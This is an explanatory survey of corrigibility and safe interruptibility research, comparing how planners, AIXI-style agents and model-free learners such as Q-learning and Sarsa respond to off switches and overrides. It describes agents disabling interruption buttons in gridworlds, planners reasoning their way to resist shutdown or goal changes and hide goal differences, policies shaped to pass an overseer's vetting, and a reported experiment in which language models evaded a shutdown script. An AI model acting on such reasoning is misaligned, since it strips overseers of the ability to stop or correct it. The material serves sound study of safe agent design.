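# Which agent designs can be corrigible or interruptible: AIXI variants, model-based planners and model-free learners compared

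## What do corrigibility and interruptibility require of an agent?

An AI agent is corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it shut it down or change its goal, and does not try to prevent, cause or undermine those corrections. Safe interruptibility is a narrower property of agents that learn. An operator can repeatedly override a safely interruptible agent, and it still learns to act as well as an agent that nobody will ever override again. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) set out the first idea in technical form, and *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) did the same for the second. Whether an agent can have either property depends largely on how it evaluates its actions.

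### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its next action, or a probability for each possible action. The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real environments often hide part of their state, so the more general theory lets the policy depend on the whole history of actions and observations.

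Some papers represent the agent's goal with a reward function, which scores single steps, and others with a utility function, which scores whole histories.

Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , where each r is the reward at one step. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The value function gives this expected sum for an agent that starts in a given state and follows a given policy. The Q-function gives the sum for taking a particular action first and then following the policy. Both depend on the policy assumed for the future, so an agent that includes future overrides in its calculation will get different values from one that leaves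 them out.

A model-free learner, such as Q-learning or Sarsa, estimates values or adjusts a policy directly from experience, without a model that predicts what the environment will do. It therefore cannot work out in advance what an off switch does, and can learn only from what has already happened. On-policy learners learn the value of the policy they follow, while off-policy learners learn the value of a different policy, usually the best one.

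A model-based planner uses a predictive model, either given or learned, to compare plans before acting. It can predict a shutdown even if it has never been shut down before.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the theoretical limit of planning. It starts with a prior over every computable environment that gives simpler environments exponentially more weight, updates those weights as observations come in, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent has a higher expected reward under that prior, but AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. An agent can be this general without planning. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents a relative of AIXI that predicts its future returns directly, without a model of the environment.

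The remaining kind of agent is uncertain of its own goal. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent must serve the human's values, but it cannot observe them and has to infer them from the human's actions. Carey (2017) explains in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such an agent has a reason to follow a shutdown instruction as long as the instruction carries information about which actions are valuable. Programmer errors in the agent's model of reward can remove that reason.

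### A robot that learns to stay indoors

Orseau and Armstrong begin with the example of a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. Carrying has the higher reward because the designers care more about it. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a human has to shut the robot down quickly and carry it back inside, so the robot gets no reward.

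Take γ = 0.9, so that a reward of r at every step adds up to r/(1 − γ), or 10r. Sorting forever is then worth 6 and carrying forever is worth 10. Once the rescues enter the robot's experience, an average trip outside pays only 0.5, and carrying is worth 5. A robot that learns from these totals will settle on sorting. The ranking flips as soon as the human steps in on more than 40 per cent of trips. (This arithmetic counts pay per job. The original diagram also has an unpaid step for going outside, and if every load needed its own unpaid step, carrying would average 0.5 a step even in dry weather, so the example would need a bigger reward for it.)

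The designers' reward function was correct and still gives a higher reward for carrying. The robot's mistake was to treat the human's interventions as part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding the interrupted episodes to fix this is likely to introduce a bias of its own. They propose instead to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent, in which a different policy takes over its actions as if the agent had decided on that behaviour itself. A suitable learning algorithm can then leave the override out of its estimates.

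A safely interruptible robot keeps walking out into the rain and gets a reward of 0.5 per job, when sorting would have given it 0.6. That is a mistake if judged by total reward, but it is what the designers want, because they never meant the interventions to count.

Staying indoors is a fairly harmless way for an agent to avoid interruptions, but disabling the interruption mechanism is worse. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test environment in which an agent can do this. The agent loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Its direct route runs through a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends. Episodes last up to 100 steps, so a freeze means a score of about −100. Pressing a button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption and makes the route only slightly longer, so the agent scores highest on average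 by pressing it.

### The 2015 desiderata

The warehouse example assumes a correct reward function. Soares and colleagues instead assume that programmers will probably get the goal wrong on the first try and need to fix it. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, which requires at least four things. The agent should tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

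They then narrow the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. Their question is what utility function U to give it, when the programmers have only a first and possibly flawed attempt at their real goals, written U_N. They list five desiderata:

1. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U must not give it an incentive to prevent the press.
3. U must not give it an incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
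4. U must give it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N.

Soares and colleagues present these as minimum conditions and say they know of no solution that meets them all. They also see a tension between the last two. Keeping every successor obedient takes time and effort that an agent devoted to U_N would spend elsewhere, and the conditions do not specify how much the agent should sacrifice.

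Later papers have reworded the list, sometimes changing what it requires. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, not to try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise to pursue goals competently. This version leaves out successors and no longer assumes that the agent maximises utility. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) also drops the ban on causing shutdown, on the grounds that an agent about to do something catastrophic might do well to encourage shutdown. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) keeps all five items but interprets the second as a rule that the agent must not stop humans from pressing the button, which concerns conduct more than incentives.

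Carey and Everitt (2023) go furthest in that direction in *Human Control*, where they define "shutdown instructability" by the agent's behaviour and its consequences. The agent must shut down whenever the human asks (obedience). It must ensure that the human asks whenever continuing would be worse, in expectation, than stopping (vigilance). Stopping must not leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline (caution), since otherwise the agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. An outsider can test this definition more easily because it doesn't require knowing what goes on inside the agent. The definition also permits some behaviour that the 2015 list forbids. For example, an agent that manipulated people into giving it more computing power while working to cure cancer, and succeeded, would still pass so long as the good outweighed the harm.

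### Obeying, influencing and being changed

Discussions of off switches often conflate three requirements: that the agent obey an override, have no incentive to affect whether the override occurs, and accept a change of goal. An agent can meet one of these and fail another.

Carey and Everitt's running example is a future chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping a person talking. It could disobey a request to stop by opening a new chat window. Or it could steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, even though it would obey if asked. Testing only whether the chatbot obeys a stop command would not reveal this second problem. An agent might also do nothing to influence whether its stop button is pressed, and then ignore the press.

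Accepting a new goal is a separate requirement from accepting interruption or shutdown. An interruption is temporary and leaves the goal unchanged, while a shutdown ends the agent's activity. After a change of goal, the agent keeps all its abilities but uses them to pursue something else, which can be worse by the standard of the old goal than being off. Suppose the operators reprogram the warehouse robot to unpack boxes that its old reward function rewarded it for sorting. An idle robot would at least leave the sorted boxes alone. Soares and colleagues call shutdown "a brute form of correction" and study it as a small model of the wider problem. An agent that passes the shutdown test may still resist having its goal rewritten.

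Interruptibility requires less than corrigibility in nearly every respect. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, the override mechanism is part of the agent, so the agent needs no motive to obey. Their theorems address whether repeated overrides leave a lasting bias in the agent's learned behaviour. They assume that the reward function is correct, and their guarantee covers only interruptions made in the ways the designers specify. The agent does not have to be honest, repair broken switches or ensure that its successors obey. When the work appeared, MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasted it with utility indifference, the 2015 proposal for balancing an agent's incentives. Utility indifference concerns interventions on an agent's goals, while safe interruptibility concerns interventions on its policy. Safe interruptibility is more demanding in one respect, because it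 also requires the agent to learn to act nearly optimally. A docile agent that learns badly could therefore satisfy most of the 2015 list of corrigibility requirements without being safely interruptible.

### Why a planner would resist

The standard argument that a planner has reason to avoid shutdown goes back to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. A planner scores possible futures by its present goal. In most futures where someone has shut it down, that goal is achieved less fully, so plans that keep it running score higher, even if it has no survival instinct.

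Thornley's set-up makes this easy to write out. Suppose the operator presses the button with probability g if the agent leaves it alone, and with a smaller probability f if the agent interferes. Let V_on be the value of staying on and V_off the value of being off, both by the agent's present goal, and let interference cost c. Interfering then changes the agent's expected score by

(g − f)(V_on − V_off) − c.

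An expected-value maximiser interferes with interruption whenever it expects a net gain from doing so. For example, suppose a warehouse robot has a planner and can disable its remote control. If uninterrupted carrying is worth 10 to the robot and its best alternative, sorting, is worth 6, it gains by disabling the control as long as doing so reduces the value it obtains by less than 4.

If V_off is larger than V_on, the agent gains by getting itself switched off, which is why the 2015 list has a separate item against this. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with too large a payoff for shutdown might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press the button. When the programmers want to change the agent's goal, V_off is the value that the old goal assigns to a future spent pursuing the new one. Even if the agent understands that its programmers meant to give it the new goal, it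 still judges the change by its current goal. It may then have a reason to hide from them that the two goals differ.

Soares and colleagues object that penalizing an agent for resistance leaves its incentive to resist in place. The agent then has a reason to look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues instead want designs in which the incentive never arises.

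The argument applies only if the planner's model includes the switch and the planner has some action that affects it. Thornley's example of an agent that meets neither condition is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which shuts down whenever people want it to. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, so staying on may serve one goal without serving the whole set. This seems right, and the formula can account for it, since enough weight on human wishes would raise V_off to V_on once someone asks for shutdown. But the safety of the switch would then depend on the designers having set those weights correctly, even though the switch was included to guard against mistakes in them.

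Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A plain instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. The models had been told to finish a task, and much of their behaviour may reflect confusion about which instruction took priority. The experiment shows that capable systems sometimes get around a shutdown, but it is much weaker evidence that they do so through the kind of calculation a planner makes.

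## When does a learning agent count as safely interruptible?

Orseau and Armstrong need a formal description of an override to say exactly when overrides have left no lasting bias in what an agent learned. They also need a standard of good performance that still makes sense when the agent can make irreversible mistakes.

### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme ⟨I, θ, π_INT⟩ has three components. The initiation function I assigns each history h a number between 0 and 1 that sets how readily an interruption starts there. For example, it could be 1 whenever a robot reaches the edge of a cliff or an operator sends a remote-control signal, and 0 otherwise. The interruption policy π_INT picks the actions during an interruption, such as backing away from the cliff or standing still. The bound θₜ, also between 0 and 1, caps the probability of an interruption at step t. A new random draw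 at each step interrupts the agent with probability θₜ · I(h).

The interruption operator, INT, mixes π_INT with the agent's base policy π, which is the policy it would follow if left alone. After history h, the interrupted agent takes action a with probability

INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) · π(a | h).

Suppose θₜ is 0.9 and the operator presses the warehouse robot's stop button, so that I(h) = 1. If the base policy would send the robot outside with probability 0.8, and the interruption policy always keeps it still, the robot goes outside with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

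θ is the chance that the agent carries out the override once someone has pressed the button, not the chance that someone presses it. A θ of 0.9 means that a pressed button fails on one step in ten.

### Why the override belongs to the agent

Treating an override as a change to the robot, not to the warehouse, keeps the learning task fixed. Going outside still has the same consequences, so its value if the robot carried on with its base policy doesn't depend on how often people override the robot. Q-learning learns this value, but Sarsa in its standard form does not.

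*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the same idea to any process that makes the executed action differ from the chosen one. Its model is an ordinary MDP plus a function that gives the probability of each executed action, given the policy and the state. This covers safety filters, human overseers and worn-out motors. An agent that ignores all such changes will ignore an overseer's changes, as intended, but it will also fail to avoid damaging itself.

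Some off switches don't fit this model. Leike and colleagues use a gridworld with a freezing cell that holds the agent in place whatever it does, which changes the environment. They point out that Orseau and Armstrong's solution relies instead on overriding the agent's action.

### Judging an agent that can fall into a trap

Convergence results in reinforcement learning usually assume that the agent can recover from any mistake and try everything again. In general environments, the agent may make a permanent mistake, such as driving off a cliff, and comparing it with an agent that never made that mistake would be pointless. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, therefore compare the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's own history.

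Write V(π, h) for the value of following policy π after history h, and V*(h) for the best value that any policy could achieve from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall disappears in the long run:

V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall disappears on average:

(1/t) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ [V*(hₖ) − V(π, hₖ)] → 0 as t → ∞.

Each condition, strong or weak, must hold with probability 1 in every environment of some chosen class. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the difference with two slot-machine arms that pay out with probability 2/3 and 1/3. Under the strong condition, the probability of pulling the better arm must tend to 1. The weak condition requires only that the proportion of pulls that go to the better arm tend to 1, so the agent can keep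 pulling the worse arm forever, as long as it does so less and less often.

The weak version of asymptotic optimality exists because the strong version is hard to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later presented Inq, an agent that explores at random and meets the strong condition if its planning horizon is bounded.

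### The definition

One more step separates the policy that produces the history from the policy under test. A policy ρ is an asymptotically optimal extension of π if π can generate the history for any length of time, and ρ, taking over at that point, would do nearly as well as the best policy. In symbols, with hₜ generated by π,

V*(hₜ) − V(ρ, hₜ) → 0,

or the same for the running average in the weak case.

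Orseau and Armstrong define a base policy π as safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π_INT, there is some sequence θₜ tending to 1 such that π is an asymptotically optimal extension of INT(π). The interrupted agent generates the history, including the overrides, but the optimality of π is measured as if no more interruptions will occur. Strong and weak safe interruptibility correspond to strong and weak asymptotic optimality.

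The agent must cope with any pattern of overrides, even one chosen foolishly or maliciously, but the designers may choose θ to suit that pattern.

### Why θ stays below 1 but tends to 1

If the operator always stopped the robot at the warehouse door, the robot would never learn what carrying boxes is worth. An override that never fails can prevent the exploration that learning needs, so θ must let it fail sometimes. But failing on a fixed share of steps forever would make it a poor safety device, so the failures must become rarer over time.

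Let θ be the probability that an attempted interruption takes effect. How fast θ can approach 1 depends on how often the agent explores. Suppose the agent has m possible actions in a state, has visited the state n times, and picks a random action with probability c/√n. Suppose also that θ is 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. Even if the operator tries to interrupt on every visit, the agent still tries each action with probability at least cc′/(mn). The sum of 1/n over infinitely many visits is infinite, so the agent is guaranteed to try every action infinitely often. If 1 − θ shrank like 1/n instead, the sum would be finite, and the agent might stop trying some actions.

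Under these schedules, θ approaches 1 slowly. With another schedule from Orseau and Armstrong, θₜ = 1 − c′/log t, the button would still fail on about 7 per cent of steps after a million steps if c′ = 1. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) points out that such rates are slow enough to cover an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may be enough in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can approach 1 faster without losing the guarantees.

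### Two policies that could both be called optimal

The optimal policy earns the most reward if nobody ever interrupts. The int-optimal policy is the base policy π for which INT(π) has the highest value, meaning that it earns the most reward with the overrides in force. A designer who wanted the most reward would aim for the int-optimal policy.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that the optimal policy is safely interruptible. This policy achieves the best possible value after every history, including those that overrides produce, so its shortfall is zero at every step for any choice of I, θ and π_INT. The theorem assumes an agent that already knows its environment, so it doesn't establish that any learning agent is safely interruptible. But it implies that a learning algorithm is safely interruptible if it converges to the optimal policy despite the overrides.

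The int-optimal policy can fail even the weak version. Orseau and Armstrong show this with an example that has two states, s₁ and s₂, and a discount factor of 0.5. In s₁, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent in s₁, while action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to s₂. In s₂, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. Overrides happen only in s₂, where they force the agent to take b.

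With no overrides, the best policy is to take a every time, for a value of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Now let the overrides happen with probability θ. Starting in s₁, this policy gets 1 at once. Its expected reward at the next step is 1 − θ, which counts for half, and after that it can get at most 1 per step. Its value is therefore at most

1 + 0.5(1 − θ) + 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 2 − θ/2,

which is no more than 1.75 once θ reaches 0.5. Staying in s₁ and taking b forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The int-optimal policy therefore takes b and never goes near s₂.

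Suppose the overrides now stop for good. From s₁ the best policy is worth 2, but the int-optimal policy still takes b and gets 1.8. The shortfall is 0.2 at every step, so its average stays at 0.2. Choosing a different θ doesn't help, because every permitted sequence tends to 1 and so eventually passes 0.5. An operator would see no resistance to the button, because the agent never goes anywhere the operator would need to press it.

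### What the definition leaves out

A permanent shutdown does not fit the definition well, because it leaves no later period in which to judge what the agent learned. Another problem is that θ stays below 1, so the override can fail. If the operator presses the button permanently and the interruption policy is to do nothing, the probabilities of failure under either schedule above sum to infinity over time. The agent would therefore return to its own policy again and again, whereas a real off switch has to work every time. Nayebi instead models shutdown as a move to a state that the agent can never leave and that gives no reward. Shutdown is then part of the environment again, so a planner can weigh it against the alternatives.

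The definition also uses a single reward function throughout, so it doesn't cover a change of goal. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) addresses that case separately.

An agent should behave differently when it knows about interruptions in advance. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that its operators interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m. If the robot acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, it might start a two-hour job at 1:30 a.m. The operators would like it to plan around the break without trying to prevent it, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

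Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, argues that the method only changes what happens after an actual interruption, so it does not help with an AI that foresees being switched off before it ever has been. This is a fair criticism of relying on the learning rules, but the definition is stricter. An agent that foresaw interruptions and kept avoiding them in ways that hurt its performance on the task would behave like the int-optimal policy, and so would fail to meet the definition. Still, the definition does not give a capable agent any reason to stay safely interruptible. Yudkowsky notes that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep it.

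The guarantees all concern the long run, so an agent could resist its operators for a million steps and still satisfy the definition. The weak version allows infinitely many serious lapses if they become rare enough. The definition also doesn't penalise irreversible harm. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that once an agent enters an inescapable "hell", it counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

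Learning to act optimally in every computable environment may require dangerous exploration. Cohen and colleagues consider strongly optimal agents in environments where no course of action leads to near-perfect rewards forever. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or eventually become impossible for the agent to bring about. Their concern is the agent's own destruction, but the theorem also applies to the destruction of its off switch.

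Because groups of learning agents often never settle on optimal behaviour, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a definition that does not depend on long-run behaviour. It requires that overrides leave enough room for exploration, and that each update to the agent's value estimates, given the current estimates, state and action, not depend on θ. They illustrate the problem with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, since this keeps Adam from using his brakes, even though they still work, and lets both cars go faster.

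A safely interruptible agent may disable its interruption mechanism for reasons unrelated to interruption. In the gridworld, the button that disables interruptions lies off the direct route, so an agent that ignores interruptions has no reason to go there. If the button lay on the shortest path to the goal, the same agent would step on it every time. A safely interruptible agent may also disable the mechanism when doing so does not reduce its reward, because Orseau and Armstrong let the optimal policy break ties arbitrarily. Carey and Everitt regard interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference, which they say need not give an agent any incentive to preserve equipment used only for shutdown.

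*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a more recent definition of interruptibility, which explicitly requires that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. It advises developers to build the override outside the agent's reasoning loop, as a privilege of the surrounding system. Orseau and Armstrong's interruption operator is similar in that it acts on whatever the base policy chooses, but their theorems assume that the interruption operator stays in place.

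## Which model-free learners ignore interruptions, and which learn to avoid them?

Whether overrides stop a model-free learner from converging to the optimal policy depends on how it updates its value estimates. After each step, the learner revises its estimate of how good its last action was, partly by predicting how well things will go from the next state. If it assumes in this prediction that it will choose its own next action, overrides don't affect the estimate. If it instead uses the action that an operator forced on it, it learns the override as part of the task.

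### Three update rules

Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa all keep a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Each algorithm then moves the old number a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · target.

Only the target differs:

- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over every action a′ available in s′.
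- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.
- Safe Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is a fresh draw from the base policy, whether or not the agent then takes that action.

Interruptions affect Sarsa's learning through a′, the next action used in its update. This action normally comes from the base policy, but during an interruption it comes from the interruption policy. Sarsa therefore learns the values of the interrupted policy. Orseau and Armstrong designed Safe Sarsa to prevent this, changing only how a′ is chosen.

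To see the size of the effect, suppose that carrying boxes keeps the warehouse robot outside and earns a reward of 1 per step, that γ is 0.9, and that the table already holds the right values for a day without overrides. Once the robot is outside, carrying has a value of 10, and standing still for one step before carrying has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now the robot goes outside, for no reward, and the operator immediately makes it stand still. Q-learning's target for "go outside" is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and so is Safe Sarsa's, as long as the base policy would have carried a box. Sarsa's target is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

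A single override has little effect on what the robot learns, but repeated overrides can change its behavior. If the operator tries to stop the robot at every step outside and succeeds with probability θ, a robot that carries boxes whenever it isn't stopped earns 1 − θ per step on average. Sarsa's value for being outside settles at 10(1 − θ), which makes going outside worth 9(1 − θ). Sorting boxes indoors is worth 6, so a robot using Sarsa learns to stay indoors once θ exceeds 1/3. Q-learning's value for going outside stays at 9 however reliable the button becomes, as long as the robot can still try every action often enough.

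### What the theorems require

Q-learning is strongly safely interruptible under three conditions (Orseau and Armstrong, Theorem 14). The environment must be a finite MDP with bounded rewards in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The learning rate α must shrink over time, but its sum must be infinite so that wrong estimates can always be corrected, and the sum of its squares must be finite so that random noise dies away. The base policy must converge to choosing the actions with the highest estimated value, while the interrupted policy must still try every action in every state infinitely often.

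The last condition limits how fast the override can become reliable. The 1/√n schedule satisfies it, and so does the 1/log t schedule if the agent explores with probability c/log t. The proof for the 1/log t schedule uses the chance that the agent reaches a distant state because its random moves happen to be right and no override interferes. If a good route takes M steps on average, this chance shrinks roughly like (1/log t) to the power 4M. The sum of these chances over all time is still infinite, so the agent is certain to keep returning to that state.

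The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a training run of realistic length. With M = 10 and c = c′ = 1, the lower bound after a million steps is below one in 10⁴⁵. That bound is for the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt every step, and real agents should do far better.

Given enough exploration, Q-learning's table converges to the same values with overrides as without them, because nothing in its target depends on θ or on the interruption policy. Sarsa's table converges too, but to values that satisfy

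Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ θ · I(s′) · Q_INT(s′) + (1 − θ · I(s′)) · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where Q_INT(s′) is the average value of the action that the interruption policy would pick in s′, and E averages over possible next states. As θ approaches 1, the Q_INT term takes over in every state where the operator always interrupts. Theorem 15 concludes that Sarsa fails even the weak version of safe interruptibility. The proof reuses the two-state example from the definition, where Sarsa learns to stay out of the state in which overrides happen and so gets 1.8 instead of 2 forever after. Without overrides, Sarsa would have converged to the optimal policy under the same conditions.

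Theorem 17 restores the strong guarantee for Safe Sarsa, under the same exploration condition as Q-learning. Safe Sarsa draws a′ from the base policy, which removes θ from the equation, so the table converges to the values that ordinary Sarsa would have reached without overrides.

### Why the on-policy label is a poor guide

Q-learning ignores overrides and Sarsa does not, which Leike and colleagues attributed to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa being on-policy. Safe Sarsa makes this explanation doubtful, since it also learns the value of its own base policy yet ignores overrides.

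Langlois and Everitt found a better dividing line with their model of modified actions, the Modified-Action MDP, or MAMDP, whose function P_A(a | π, s) gives the probability of each executed action. They distinguish the virtual policy, which is the policy the agent has learned, from the empirical policy, which describes the actions that are executed. In an ordinary MDP the two are identical, and several ways of defining the best policy all pick out the same one. Once something modifies the actions, these definitions come apart:

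- **Reward maximisation** looks for the policy with the highest expected total of rewards actually received. Evolution strategies work this way. They try out many slightly different policies, compare the totals and move towards the policies that scored well, without looking at individual steps. The result is the best policy given the modifications.
- **Bellman optimality** looks for values that satisfy Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)], and for a policy that picks the highest-valued action. This is Q-learning's objective. P_A doesn't appear in the equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without modifications.
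- **Virtual policy value** replaces the maximum with an action drawn from the virtual policy. The solution is again the best policy for a world without modifications. Langlois and Everitt's Virtual Sarsa has this objective, and its update is the same as that of Safe Sarsa.
- **Empirical policy value** replaces the maximum with an action drawn from P_A, meaning the action executed. This is ordinary Sarsa's objective, and Langlois and Everitt call the algorithm Empirical Sarsa. The resulting policy takes account of modifications at later steps but not of any modification to the present action.

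Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa are both on-policy, but only one of them ignores overrides. These results also extend the Q-learning theorem from interruptions to any modification of the agent's actions, including modifications that depend on its whole policy.

A learner can respond to modifications in two ways. It may steer towards states where the modification doesn't apply, for example by disabling an off switch in advance or going where nobody is watching. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. Or it may shape its policy to avoid triggering the modification, for example by looking harmless to an overseer who inspects the policy, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. Reward maximisation creates both incentives, empirical policy value creates only the state incentive, and Bellman optimality and virtual policy value create neither. In another experiment,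 a supervisor vetted the policy in simulation before letting the agent act. Empirical Sarsa avoided the task that the supervisor oversaw, and only the evolution strategy shaped its policy to pass the vetting.

Sometimes no policy satisfies empirical policy value. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state and three actions. Action 1 ends the episode with a value of 2, action 2 ends it with −2, and action 3 pays 1 and lets the agent choose again. With γ = 0.9, action 3 is worth at least 2.8 unless the agent always picks it, so the agent should pick it more often. But if the agent always picks it, an overseer replaces each later choice with action 2, and the value of action 3 drops to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. The agent should then switch to action 1, after which action 3 looks best again. They can therefore prove that Empirical Sarsa converges only where a solution exists.

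### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested whether agents that ignore human overrides also fail to avoid damaging themselves, using two gridworlds that Leike and colleagues had designed.

Off-Switch is the grid with the freezing cell and the button that disables that cell. In Whisky-Gold, the agent walks towards gold worth 50 points and passes a flask of whisky worth 5. If it drinks the whisky, random moves replace 90 per cent of its chosen actions from then on. Langlois and Everitt shrank the Whisky-Gold grid to make learning easier and biased the random moves away from the gold, so that drinking would still lower the agent's score.

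They ran each algorithm 15 times for 100 million steps, according to the main text, though the appendix gives ten runs of 10 million. They then checked which way the trained policy went at the first choice.

| Algorithm | Objective | Next action used in the update | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | The one with the highest value | No | Yes |
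| Virtual Sarsa | Virtual policy value | A draw from the learned policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Empirical policy value | The one executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reward maximisation | None, since it scores whole episodes | Yes | No |

No algorithm both left the off switch alone and refused the whisky. Q-learning values the position after drinking as if it could still walk straight to the gold, so the whisky seems to add 5 points with no downside. The same assumption makes it treat the interruption cell as harmless. Virtual Sarsa's result on the off switch is less certain than the others, because individual runs switched between disabling it and leaving it alone during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used in that experiment.

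Designers can get both cases right by choosing what the agent records as its action. Suppose the agent meant to go right after drinking, but a random move took it left. If it records the executed action, "left", Q-learning learns nothing bad about going right. If it records the intended action, "right", Q-learning learns that going right no longer works well for a drunk agent, and so learns to avoid the whisky. Designers could therefore record the executed action during human overrides and the intended action when the agent's own machinery fails. This works only if the modification depends only on the state and the policy's action probabilities in that state. Designers must also know in advance which kind of modification they are dealing with, which would be difficult if, for example, a robot's motor jammed while its operator was pressing the stop button.

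### Deep learning agents

The guarantees for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa apply to agents that store their values in tables, whereas practical agents use neural networks. In 2017, Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents for a million steps each. Rainbow is a deep version of Q-learning, and A2C is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. In the off-switch gridworld, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not.

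Rainbow's good behaviour depended on two engineering choices. One was which action to log during an interruption. The gridworld replaced the agent's intended move, left, with up, and Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow updated its estimate for "up". If Rainbow had updated its estimate for "left", it would have learned that going left gets it stuck.

The other choice concerned multi-step returns, a standard part of Rainbow that Leike and colleagues left out. A multi-step target adds up the rewards from several steps the agent took, then uses an estimate for the rest. With three steps, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky because its targets included the effects of the random moves. They would include the effects of overrides in the same way. This common way of speeding up learning can therefore make an off-policy agent lose its indifference to interruptions,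 and an operator couldn't tell from the agent's name whether it had been used.

When Leike and colleagues replaced only Rainbow's update rule with Sarsa's, the agent avoided the whisky. The network and the environment stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the update rule made the difference.

Another option is to change the source of the reward. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent learned from a human's preferences between clips of behaviour instead of from points, and it never pressed the button in 100 trials on the same gridworld. But the agent was safe because the human disliked seeing the button pressed, not because of how the agent handles overrides.

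### Several learners at once

A learner that passes the test alone can fail it when other agents are present, because it treats their overrides as part of the environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues studied this under their own definition, which requires that agents explore enough and that their updates not depend on θ. They call a learning rule neutral if θ affects neither the update nor the recorded experience, given the state, all the agents' actions and the current value estimates. Q-learning is neutral, but Sarsa isn't, because its recorded experience includes a next action that may have come from an override. A single agent with a neutral rule meets their definition if it explores enough.

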